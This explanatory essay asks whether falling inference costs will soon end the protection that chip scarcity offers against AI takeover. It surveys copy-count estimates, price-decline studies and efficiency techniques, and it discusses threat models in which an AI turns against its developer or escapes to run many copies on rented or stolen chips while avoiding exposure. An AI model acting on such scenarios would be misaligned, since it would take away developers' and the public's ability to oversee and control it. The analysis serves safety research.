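# Whether inference efficiency gains make compute-scarcity arguments short-lived

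## What is the compute-scarcity argument, and why might it expire?

The compute-scarcity argument is a reason for optimism that AI systems will not seize control of the world from people, a scenario known as AI takeover. Running an AI model takes specialised chips, and the supply of them is limited. If the first dangerous AI is about as able as a skilled person, one copy poses about as much threat as one skilled person, and a takeover would need a very large number of copies working at once. Proponents of the argument think there are too few chips to run that many.

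How long a compute shortage protects people from a dangerous AI depends heavily on how much computing each copy of the AI needs, and the cost of running an AI of a given ability falls several-fold a year. A shortage that protects people when the AI first appears could end within a few years.

### Chips, tokens and copies

Developers first train a model, a long computation that sets its parameters (the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine its behaviour). Inference is running the trained model to produce output. A language model writes one token, or about three quarters of an English word, at a time. Each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter in use, so a model using 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that analysts use as a benchmark, performs at most about a thousand trillion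 operations a second, enough in theory for 5,000 such tokens. Real output is lower because the chip also has to fetch the parameters from memory. Operators recover part of the loss by batching, which means serving many requests together so that they share each fetch.

A copy is one running instance of a model working on its own task. Duplicating the model's file takes almost no resources, but running it takes chip time. Many copies can share one set of chips, but they also split its output, so ten thousand copies on hardware with the capacity for a hundred would each run at a hundredth of full speed. The number of copies alone is therefore a poor measure of how much work they can do. Most estimates are given in human-equivalents, where one human-equivalent is the amount of AI work that matches one person's working output on the tasks the AI can do.

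### How much work the world's chips could do

In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed estimated the limit using tests in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave people and models the same software tasks. On the tasks that models could complete, caseymilkweed calculated that about $80 of model use at public prices replaced 13 hours of human labour, or roughly $6 per hour. Renting an H100 from Amazon's cloud service cost about twice that per hour, so by this estimate half an hour of H100 time does an hour of expert work.

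The research group Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's installed chips had the combined computing power of about 4 million H100s at the end of 2024. Running only inference at full capacity, those chips could supply 8 million hours of work every hour. Even an AI able to do every white-collar job would therefore have added only about 1 percent to the world's workforce of about a billion knowledge workers.

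The post is about economic impact and does not discuss takeover, but its estimate gives the scarcity argument its strongest form when applied to takeover. Even if one AI ran on every chip, leaving none for training, paying customers or any AI on the human side, knowledge workers would still outnumber its copies by more than a hundred to one. A real attempt would have a fraction of those chips. The AI could not quickly get more, because new chips come from a few factories that take years to build, so people would have time to study a dangerous system before it could win.

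The 8 million could easily be wrong by several times in either direction. Public prices include the developer's margin, so an hour of labour probably costs less than $6 in computing. But $12 is a high price for an hour of H100 time. At $3, $6 would buy two hours, and the world total would drop to 2 million. The post also cites RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which an eight-hour agent run cost about $123, or $15 an hour, two and a half times the rate caseymilkweed used. The comparison with a billion workers also leaves out sleep and weekends. A billion people working 40 hours a week supply around 240 million hours of work per clock hour, which makes the AI share a little over 3 percent.

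A harder problem is that the half-hour rate covers only tasks that models could finish at the time. Tasks they could not finish might require far more compute when a later model first completes them, and a takeover would presumably consist largely of such tasks.

### Who applies scarcity to takeover

Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes the threat that compute scarcity would block. He imagines AIs of no more than human ability winning through numbers, speed and coordination. They would be numerous because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky estimates that whoever built the first human-level system could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

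In *Scaling inference*, Kidd (2025) argued that this had become "much less plausible". OpenAI had just shown with o1 and o3 that a model gives better answers if it first generates a long chain of reasoning. That reasoning is expensive. At its highest setting, o3 cost about $3,000 for a single task from ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles. If the first human-level systems ran at prices like that, deploying them would cost around 1,000 times more than people had expected. However, Kidd became slightly more worried about a single system much cleverer than any person, for which the number of copies matters less. He also noted that inference costs were falling about tenfold a year, which would eliminate a thousandfold premium in three years.

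In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) applied the same reasoning to AI policy in general. He calculated that if a model's ability comes from using 100 times more inference per task, the developer's chips can run only a hundredth as many copies on the day training ends (or as many copies at a hundredth of the speed). For a while, human-level AI might even cost more than people doing the same work, and policymakers and safety researchers could examine it before it had much effect. This assumes that developers use the extra inference to serve users.

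Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected in a long comment under Kidd's post that developers might spend the compute on training instead. A developer can have an expensive model solve hard problems at length, remove the dead ends, and train the next model on the clean solutions, so that the new model reaches the answer without the search. Gwern's precedent was DeepMind's Go-playing programs, which ended up superhuman and cheap to run. On this account, the thousandfold premium falls to a hundredfold, then tenfold, then disappears. A high running cost would also give the developer a reason to keep the model in-house and continue training, in which case outsiders would never get the period of study that Ord describes.

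*Have you considered the quantity of inference silicon required?* includes an exchange with the same disagreement about how much compute training and running an AI take. A commenter expected a warning period, because anyone who wanted enough copies to matter would first have to spend very large sums on expanding chip production. The reply cited a forecasting model in which training an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) takes about 13 orders of magnitude more compute than running one for a working year. At that ratio there is no shortage, since the training hardware could do more work than all of humanity. Karnofsky's scenario also needs a large ratio, though a much smaller one than this.

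At OpenAI, Sam Altman used a version of the argument to support moving faster. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that reaching AGI soon would probably make the later stages slower, because there would be "less of a compute overhang", meaning a stock of chips already in place when the software to exploit them arrives. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents this case sympathetically, though neither of its two authors fully accepts it, and they count whether the overhang will grow or shrink among the main points in dispute. Altman's reasoning assumes that scarcity will end, since the reason to hurry is that chips become cheaper and more plentiful. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* argued that by working to expand the world's chip supply, Altman is enlarging the overhang he warned about.

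Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, argued that physics limits efficiency gains. He claimed that the human brain already computes close to the thermodynamic limit for a machine of its kind and that chipmakers are nearing the end of miniaturisation, so an AI could not make itself millions of times more efficient overnight by rewriting its own code. If he is right, there is a limit to how far the computing needed per copy can fall. He was "not arguing that AGI is not a threat", and expected a hostile AI to work covertly or to out-compete people slowly in the economy. The first reply under the post was that efficiency hardly matters if an AI can build a brain the size of a factory. That seems right, but someone would still have to make the chips for it, and Cannell's limit would mean that many were needed.

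Byrnes (2023) disagrees most sharply, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He gave 75 percent odds that, after a few years of work on the algorithm, a single high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run an AI with the abilities of the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. He reasoned from the brain, whose useful computation he put at no more than about a hundred trillion operations a second, within reach of one gaming graphics card. On that view, computing was already too plentiful for the scarcity argument to hold. He granted that the amount needed still matters. In one of his scenarios, an AI rebuilds industry after a catastrophe with a growing workforce of robots, and he conceded that this "basically falls apart" if each robot needs 10,000 high-end chips. His estimate describes what a mature algorithm might need, possibly one quite unlike today's language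 models, so it bears more on how far computing per copy could eventually fall than on how much the first dangerous system will need.

### The copies relation

All these positions are claims about the quantities in one relation:

copies = computing power available × share used ÷ computing needed per copy

or, in symbols,

N = C × s ÷ c

Here C is the stock of chips in H100-equivalents, s is the fraction of it that runs the AI in question, and c is the number of H100-equivalents needed to run one copy at the pace of one person. In *Compute as People*, C is 4 million, s is 1 and c is 0.5, which gives N = 8 million. Kidd and Ord expect c to start high, and Byrnes expects it to end very low.

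Building more chips raises C and efficiency gains lower c, and the two effects multiply. If the stock of chips triples in a year while c falls to a fifth, N grows fifteenfold. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The report also says the world's stock tripled that year. The total includes chips from Google and Amazon, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier 4 million. Even with c held at 0.5, 16 million H100-equivalents would run 32 million copies.

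Caseymilkweed projected that if inference costs kept falling tenfold a year, the world's chips could do the work of 1 percent of knowledge workers in 2025, 10 percent in 2026 and all of them in 2027. That projection leaves out growth in the number of chips, but multiplying by that growth while still dividing by the full fall in prices would count cheaper hardware twice. The price of a token falls both because better models and software need less computation (algorithmic efficiency) and because a dollar buys more computation (hardware price-performance). Only algorithmic efficiency lowers c, because cheaper hardware is already included in C.

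The quantities also affect one another. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* points out that a developer with twice the computing power can run twice as many copies and also train a better model, which gets more output from each unit of inference. A larger C therefore tends to lower c. Over time, c falls for abilities that models already have, but it may start high for each new ability. The fixed-capability cost is the cost of reaching the same level of performance as time passes, and the frontier cost is the cost of running the best models available at each date. The scarcity argument draws on both, because a dangerous ability first appears at the frontier and then becomes cheaper.

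Scarcity protects people as long as N stays below the threatening copy count, which is the number of copies a given AI would need for a takeover attempt to have a serious chance of success. The protection window is the time between when the dangerous ability first appears and when that many copies can run.

### Three pools of chips

C and s depend on whose chips the AI is using, and they vary so much that a single figure for "the number of copies" is misleading.

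In Karnofsky's scenario, an AI turns against its developer while running in the developer's own data centres, where it can use the chips that trained it without paying rent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from around 400,000 a year earlier, and that Anthropic probably had more than 1 million. If each copy needs half an H100, OpenAI's entire fleet could run 3.4 million copies, but only if none of it were used for training, research or paying customers. A fleet of this kind grows about fourfold a year, faster than the world's total stock of AI computing power.

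**A rogue AI on rented or stolen chips.** A rogue AI is one that pursues its own aims outside the control of its developer or any lawful user. Scarcity constrains this kind of AI most. Ord observes that whoever steals a model still faces the full cost of running it, and a model that escapes on its own would be in the same position. At $12 an hour for an H100 and half an H100 per copy, 10,000 copies cost $60,000 an hour, or more than $500 million a year. The very large blocks of chips belong to a few owners, and renting one is conspicuous. Anthropic, for example, agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year for one of xAI's data centres and part of another. But a fall in c also helps the AI most directly in this case, because after a tenfold saving the same money pays for 100,000 copies.

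About 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. At two copies per H100-equivalent, an AI could have run 24 to 32 million copies on them. To use these chips, it would have to be running already in most of the world's data centres or take them over. The five developers with the most computing power together probably had less than half of the total. The rest was spread across cloud customers, smaller developers and systems such as those that rank social media posts.

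## How fast does the cost of a fixed level of capability fall?

Forecasting how long scarcity will last requires knowing how fast c, the computing needed per copy, falls once an AI has a given ability. Developers rarely publish how many chips their models run on, so researchers work from prices. They choose a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and look up the price of the cheapest model that reached that score at each date. The slope of a curve through those prices gives the yearly fall in price.

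### Early estimates

*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024) tracks the lowest price of a model that reaches a given score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. In November 2021, GPT-3 was the only publicly available model that could score 42, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, the cheapest model with that score, a small one from Meta's Llama family, cost $0.06. The price had fallen a thousandfold, or tenfold a year. For a score of 83, which GPT-4 first reached in March 2023, the price fell 62-fold in about 20 months, a slightly faster rate. Appenzeller, writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the method "far from perfect". Developers may have trained their models on MMLU questions, deliberately or not, and he searched only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

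In March 2025, Epoch AI extended the method to six benchmarks, treating each new record score as a threshold and tracking the price of reaching it. These prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, fell 40-fold a year.

The top of that range deserves little weight. Epoch AI fitted a trend wherever it had at least four prices, and the 900 figure appears to come from exactly four, for models that matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond between May and December 2024. GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens, and the last of the four, Microsoft's Phi 4, cost $0.12. Phi 4 just met the threshold of 53 percent. If it had scored one point lower, the cheapest qualifying model that month would have been DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48.

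Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. When it excluded prices from before 2024, the median decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year.

### What it costs to run a whole test

Price per token can be misleading because a reasoning model with cheap tokens may write far more of them. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT (2026) therefore measured the cost of running an entire benchmark. They took the lowest token prices available at each date from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tracks AI models, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests.

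The data run from April 2024 to November 2025. The largest set, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. The second benchmark is a mock version of the AIME, a mathematics competition. The third, SWE-bench Verified, tests whether models can fix real faults in software projects, and its set has only 21 prices for 19 models.

For each benchmark they estimated the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t + error

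where price is the cost of running the benchmark and t is time in years. The logit of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 100 percent, where each further point is harder to gain. The coefficient β₁ captures how much more a better score costs on any given date. β₂ is the quantity of interest, the yearly change in the logarithm of price when the score stays the same. On GPQA Diamond it comes to about −1.67, so each year the price falls to e^−1.67, or 19 percent, of what it was. That is a 5.3-fold fall.

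The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, since a cost-conscious buyer would choose from these. In this sample, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90 percent interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on the AIME questions (5.3 to 25.9). Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as 5 to 10 times a year. The rates drop to 3.8 and 7.0 when every model is included, probably because many developers were optimising for something else, such as speed. Gundlach and colleagues compare their results with those of Erol and colleagues (2025), who tracked the expected cost of one correct answer and found that it fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

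Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why they find a much slower fall in cost than Epoch AI does. They count all the tokens a model uses, their data start later and so miss the first years of the market, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

Only the last of these is convincing. Epoch AI had left reasoning models out of its sample because they use so many tokens. It also compared the full cost of its evaluations with token prices and found similar trends. Where the two differed most, the rates were 200-fold and 400-fold a year. The later start should have raised the estimate, since Epoch AI's own rates rose when it dropped the early data. But a single cheap release can greatly change a slope fitted to four prices, and has less effect in a larger sample.

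### New capabilities get cheaper fastest

The two studies also follow capabilities of different ages. Epoch AI starts tracking each threshold when a model sets a record, whereas Gundlach and colleagues pool new and old levels of performance. When they separate the levels, they find that models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores became 31 times cheaper a year, and those in the lowest band only 1.7 times cheaper.

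In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI in September 2026, Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell 13-fold a year on average, with declines of 16- to 19-fold on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. It fell fastest, at 75-fold a year, when a model had only just reached a score, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. In one example, a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop.

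High scores are mostly recent, so the same effect may largely explain the gap between Gundlach and colleagues' top and bottom bands. This matters for compute-scarcity arguments because a dangerous ability would be new when it first caused concern. If the decline slowed evenly from the first of Roodman and Bye's rates to the second, the ability would be about 350 times cheaper after two years. However, they suggest that the price plunges early partly because the first company to reach a level can charge a premium only briefly, so part of the drop would not reflect any saving in computation.

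### Averages across the market

Economists who study the whole market find much slower declines. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts models into three price tiers and estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years in the cheapest tier, 1.55 in the middle and 3.59 in the most expensive, though an exponential curve fits all three badly and explains only 3 percent of the variation in the most expensive. Because the tiers are defined by price, each holds different models every year, and a given ability moves down a tier when it gets cheap enough, so these figures do not measure the cost of a fixed capability. Developers also tend to fill the top tier with more demanding models, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model available rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

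*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) holds capability fixed by combining scores from 64 benchmarks into a single measure and regressing 18 months of list prices on it. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by only about 40 percent a year, or 1.7-fold (95 percent interval 10 to 59 percent). Models already on sale hardly changed in price. The decline came from new models that offered more capability for similar money, and half of it occurred in two months, February and September 2025. The price at constant capability did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

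With a similar regression, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the cost of a fixed level of capability fell by about 70 percent a year between February 2024 and October 2026. It weights each model by the tokens customers bought, which can make the fall steeper because customers move to models that have become cheaper. Zhu's one check with usage weights, on 56 models in 2025, also gave a steeper fall.

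| Estimate | Price it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | Cheapest model at two MMLU scores, 2021–2024 | about 10-fold |
| Epoch AI | Cheapest model at record scores on six benchmarks, 2021–2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark at a fixed score, 2024–2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a score on five benchmarks, 2023–2026 | 13-fold |
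| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Average token at fixed capability, weighted by use, 2024–2026 | 3.3-fold |
| Zhu | Average listed token at fixed capability, 2025–2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Du | Token within a price tier, 2020–2026 | 1.2- to 1.9-fold |

Averaging explains only part of the gap between Zhu and the studies that follow the cheapest model. Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level, which fell only 37 percent a year for the upper half of models and 57 percent for the top quarter. One likely reason for the slower decline is that Zhu's measure covers many abilities. A small model may match an old flagship on science questions but be worse at nearly everything else, so a single exam can overstate the saving. Zhu also measures price per token, which misses any saving from models that need fewer tokens per answer.

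An AI attempting a takeover, or a developer running one, would look for the cheapest adequate model, so studies that follow the cheapest model are more relevant here than averages across listings. But the model would need broad ability, which no single exam establishes, so the rates of decline these studies report are probably too high for this purpose.

### How much of the fall is less computation?

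The price of a fixed capability can fall because of algorithmic efficiency, cheaper hardware or thinner profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues separated the three by using open-weight models. Any company with suitable chips can host such a model, so competition should hold its price close to the cost of running it. In their main sample, open-weight prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold a year on the AIME questions. They attribute any further price decline in the whole market to competition reducing profit margins.

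Finally, the authors remove the effect of cheaper hardware, using an Epoch AI estimate that hardware performance per dollar improves by around 30 percent a year, a factor of 1.3.

| Benchmark | Total yearly fall | Profit margins | Hardware price-performance | Algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 1.15 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| AIME questions | 11.7 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3.6 |

In each row the three factors multiply to the total, allowing for rounding. Gundlach and colleagues report slightly less for algorithmic efficiency, 3.2 and 3.3, because they divide by 1.43. That treats the 30 percent as a fall in cost, but a 30 percent gain in performance per dollar lowers cost by only 23 percent. The difference is much smaller than the statistical uncertainty, which runs from about 1.5 to 7 or 8 on both benchmarks. If the sample includes every open-weight model, not just the most efficient,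 the fall on GPQA Diamond shrinks to 1.2-fold a year, and cheaper hardware would account for all of it.

In an earlier post, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues removed the hardware effect differently, by comparing what hosts charged in 2025 for open-weight models of different ages. Old and new models ran on the same generation of chips, so the newer ones could be cheaper only by needing less work or running more efficiently. The researchers estimated an efficiency gain of 3- to 10-fold a year. The low end came from a regression across all models, and the high end came from tracking record-low prices within score bands, which gave about 12-fold on average.

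Both versions assume that open-weight prices reflect cost, which they may not. Hosts charge extra for speed, and a host with many customers can batch more requests together, which lowers its costs without any improvement in the model. The error could also go the other way. If OpenAI or Anthropic improve their efficiency faster than open-weight developers do, some of what the table assigns to margins is a real saving in computation.

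Profit margins can be large. Du notes that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 launched in early 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI's o1 cost $15, and infers that o1's price reflected market power more than cost. Efficiency may still explain some of the gap, because Du also credits DeepSeek with a design that uses only 37 billion of a model's 671 billion parameters for each token. Prices may also be below cost. In a comment under Roodman and Bye's post, Nils H. Lehr pointed out that AI companies run at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the price decline.

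Du's decomposition attributes −0.9 percent of the cost reduction to hardware and slightly more than 100 percent to a residual, which Du interprets as technology. A residual includes everything the other terms miss, such as lower profit margins, so it cannot measure the savings in computation.

Demand can also move prices. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported in October that several public indexes of token prices had fallen sharply in recent months, which raised doubts about the strength of demand for computing power. If sellers cut prices because customers are scarce, running a copy of a model still takes as much computing as before.

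### A fixed stock of chips and a fixed budget

Which of these savings allows more copies of an AI to run depends on what limits the AI. If it has a fixed stock of chips, such as those in its developer's data centre, only algorithmic efficiency increases the number of copies. If algorithmic efficiency triples, the same chips can run three times as many. Thinner profit margins lower customers' prices without freeing up any chips, and cheaper hardware helps only once someone buys more of it.

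If an AI instead rents its computing on a fixed budget, the number of copies it can run is that budget divided by the price of running one, and all three savings reduce that price.

Suppose two AIs each start with 1,000 copies, one with a fixed set of chips and the other with a fixed budget. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the first can run 27,000 copies after three years. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, the second can afford between 125,000 and a million, provided it can find enough chips to rent. If the world's stock of chips has not grown, any copies it runs beyond 27,000 use computing that would otherwise have served other customers.

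The same distinction applies to Kidd's estimate that a thousandfold cost premium would disappear in three years. At a threefold reduction each year, the computing required would take more than six years to fall a thousandfold. If the world's stock of chips also kept tripling each year, the number of copies it could run would grow ninefold a year and increase a thousandfold in a little over three years, but about half of that growth would come from building more chips.

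The threefold figure is an average over capabilities of all ages. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell faster at high scores than at low ones, even among open-weight models, where competition between hosts should keep prices close to cost. For a new ability, c may therefore fall by considerably more than a factor of three in the first year.

### From exam questions to agent work

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions that a model answers in a single response. A takeover would consist of long projects, in which an AI works as an agent, using tools and building on its own earlier steps. The closest benchmark to agent work in Gundlach and colleagues' data is SWE-bench Verified, where the price fell 4.7-fold a year. That is in line with the exams, but the estimate uses only 13 observations and its 90 percent interval runs from 0.7 to 32. At the lower end, the price would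 have risen by almost half each year. Much of the bill on this benchmark is for stored text that the model rereads, and the researchers used current prices for that text throughout because they had no historical ones.

Zhu also tried to estimate how the price of a completed task had changed, but could not establish that it had fallen, because all twelve resulting intervals include zero. The main obstacle was that Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens each model uses per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* uses Artificial Analysis's cost-per-task data to estimate that the price fell about 30-fold in a year. That figure comes from a software company's blog and tracks the cheapest models, whereas Zhu averages over the market.

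Ord's view is that models which succeed by thinking longer impose lasting costs on every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* objects that the price of reaching any given capability level drops rapidly. This is well supported for exam questions, but there is too little data to say how rapidly the price drops for long agent tasks.

Two models with equal exam scores can also differ greatly on long tasks. An agent that gets each of 100 dependent steps right 99 percent of the time completes 37 percent of its tasks. At 98 percent per step, it completes 13 percent. Exams are too noisy to detect a gap that small. Epoch AI found that two evaluations of the same model on GPQA Diamond differed by 2.9 points on average. A cheap model that matches an expensive one on the exam might need several times as many attempts at a long project, which would use up much of the saving.

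Estimates of the price decline can be too high if models were trained on test questions. Zhu checked nine of the benchmarks that tie older and newer models to a common scale, and six showed signs that some models had seen the questions in training. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of the models but reduced the estimated price decline from 40 to 29 percent a year.

Mira, a commenter on Roodman and Bye's post, expected the cost of finished work to fall much more slowly than the cost of exam answers, because finished work also includes retries, checking and a person who approves the result. A rogue AI would not need the person, but it would still need the retries and checking, and probably more of both than a business would, since a mistake could expose it.

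## Where do the savings come from, and will they continue?

Algorithmic efficiency has improved about threefold a year, and how long that can last depends on where the gains come from. Developers can lower c by building models that need fewer operations per token or fewer tokens per task, by making each operation cheaper, or by using more of each chip's capacity.

### Smaller and sparser models

In distillation, developers train a small model to reproduce a large model's answers to a great many questions. If a model with 10 billion parameters can then do a job that used to take one with 100 billion, each token takes a tenth of the operations.

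Developers can also train a small model for much longer, which takes more training compute than necessary to reach a given score but saves compute every time the model is used. *Chip Huyen on How to Optimize LLM Inference* (Koopmans, 2026) reports an estimate by Huyen, who wrote a textbook on AI engineering, that a model uses 10 to 100 times as much compute for inference over its life as for training. If the ratio is 100, a developer who uses ten times as much training compute to cut inference compute tenfold reduces the total from 101 units to 20, where one unit is the original training compute. The tenfold cut may require more training than that, however. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that it takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. At 100 times, the total would rise slightly, to 110 units.

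A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek's design uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about an eighteenth of the operations of a conventional "dense" model of the same size, which uses all of them. The reduction in computation is smaller when comparing models of equal quality, because the dense model would probably perform better. The whole model also has to fit in memory, including the experts that a given token skips.

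Gundlach and colleagues found that among open-weight models, mixture-of-experts models were often the best value at higher scores on GPQA Diamond, while dense models were cheaper at the lowest scores. They suspect that experts stop being useful below some critical size, which would limit how finely developers can divide a model. Their comparison cannot isolate the effect of the design, because the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may also have had better training data.

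### Getting more out of each chip

Models have traditionally stored each parameter as a 16-bit number. Quantization rounds these numbers to 8 or 4 bits, which cuts the memory they occupy to a half or a quarter. The chip then spends less time fetching them, and chips built for short numbers also do the arithmetic faster. The rounding makes the model somewhat less accurate.

Fetching matters because an H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. With 16-bit parameters, a single request needs only about one operation per byte, so nearly all of the chip's arithmetic capacity is idle. Batching uses that capacity by having many requests share each fetch. In this simplified case, the chip is fully busy at about 300 requests per batch, and larger batches save nothing more.

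Batches that large are hard to fit in memory. As a model generates text, it keeps a record of every earlier token to refer back to, and for a batch of long tasks these records can take up more memory than the parameters do. Developers shrink them by letting several parts of the model share one record, storing it at lower precision, or discarding entries the model rarely uses. If the record shrinks to an eighth of its size, about eight times as many long requests fit in the same space.

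Speculative decoding uses idle arithmetic in another way. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes little longer than writing a single token. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and then supplies one token of its own. If it accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the draft is k tokens long, the average number of tokens per pass is

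(1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and k = 4, the average is about 3.4 tokens, and a longer draft cannot raise it above 5. The gain also shrinks when batches are full, because the chip then has little spare arithmetic capacity for checking drafts.

In *The efficient frontier of LLM inference*, written for the hosting company Baseten, Kiely (2026) classes batch size and quantization as ways to manage trade-offs. He lists speculative decoding and better low-level software among the techniques that improve the whole range of options.

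### Which gains can repeat?

Savings from keeping chips busy and from lowering precision are both limited. If a chip runs at a quarter of its theoretical speed, perfect software could make it at most four times faster. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts memory use by a factor of four, and only two more halvings remain before each parameter is a single bit. Accuracy would probably suffer badly before then. At a rate of threefold a year, a fourfold saving would be used up in about 15 months.

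Better training has no such obvious limit. Developers can distill each new flagship model into a better small model than the last. They can also keep training models to reach an answer in fewer tokens, as Gwern expected. The switch from a dense design to a mixture of experts happens only once, although later models can use a smaller share of their parameters for each token. If efficiency keeps improving threefold a year for long, most of the gain will have to come from training.

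Part of that gain, however, comes from using more chips for training. Tadepalli uses an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year. By Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate of the tradeoff between training and inference compute, putting all of that growth into training small models for longer would cut inference costs between 2- and 4.5-fold a year, about as much as the entire measured gain. The real contribution must be smaller, since developers have also used the extra compute to build larger and more capable models. But if a chip shortage stopped training compute from growing, this part of the gain would shrink.

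### How much room is left?

The human brain gives a rough idea of how far c could fall. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second are enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. That is about the top speed of one H100. At caseymilkweed's rate of half an H100 per human-equivalent, AI already needs less compute than that on the tasks it can complete.

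Carlsmith's figure is not a firm lower limit. It is very uncertain, and the method he relied on most gave a range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. It also estimates what would be enough to match a brain. A machine designed for particular work might need far less, because a brain also has to see, move and run a body, and evolution had to build it from living cells. A language model with 100 billion parameters in use writes 10 tokens a second, faster than anyone can type, with 2 trillion operations a second, which is 500 times less than Carlsmith's figure. The comparison shows that some skilled work can run on this little compute, but not that a full human equivalent could, because the model lacks many human abilities.

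For training, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that software could become about 12 orders of magnitude more efficient before it reached physical limits. About five of these would let the first human-level AI learn as efficiently as a human, whose learning Forethought puts at about 10^24 operations, or 30 years of brain computation at Carlsmith's rate. The other seven would go beyond human efficiency, and Forethought is very uncertain about them.

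On this account, inference has less room to improve than training. Gundlach and colleagues treat a model's size as proportional to the square root of its training compute. A hundredfold gain in training efficiency would then allow a model ten times smaller, so 12 orders of magnitude in training would become about six in inference. At threefold a year, even six would take more than twelve years to use up. Physical limits are therefore unlikely to end the savings within a protection window of a few years. If the savings slow that soon, it will more likely be because researchers find further improvements harder to make.

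### Why gains might slow

Researchers can find each idea only once, and they tend to find the easy ones first. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

So far, developers have sustained efficiency gains by hiring. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Companies cannot keep hiring at that rate for long. Across the whole sector, research and engineering staff grow by about 23 percent a year. If research effort grew at that rate and its relation to efficiency stayed the same, efficiency would eventually improve by only about 25 percent a year, unless AI did the research that the additional staff would have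 done.

Many past gains also depended on growing scale. In another study that Tadepalli draws on, Gundlach and other colleagues retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. The rest came from changes whose benefit grows with the amount of compute, so this kind of progress could slow if the largest training runs stopped growing. The study covers training, so its result may not carry over to inference.

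Small models may also lose breadth, because a model with a tenth of the parameters can store fewer facts and skills. The model can look facts up, but that takes extra tokens and does not replace a missing skill. A loss of breadth would fit Roodman and Bye's finding that the cost of a given score falls fastest at first, though falling profit margins could produce the same pattern. The loss matters less for an AI that can divide a project among several specialised models.

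History is a weaker reason to expect a slowdown. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster than the price of electricity, computing, batteries or DNA sequencing ever did. Those technologies therefore offer no precedent for such a pace lasting, but they are an imperfect guide to AI because none of them could do its own research.

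### Tadepalli's two conditions

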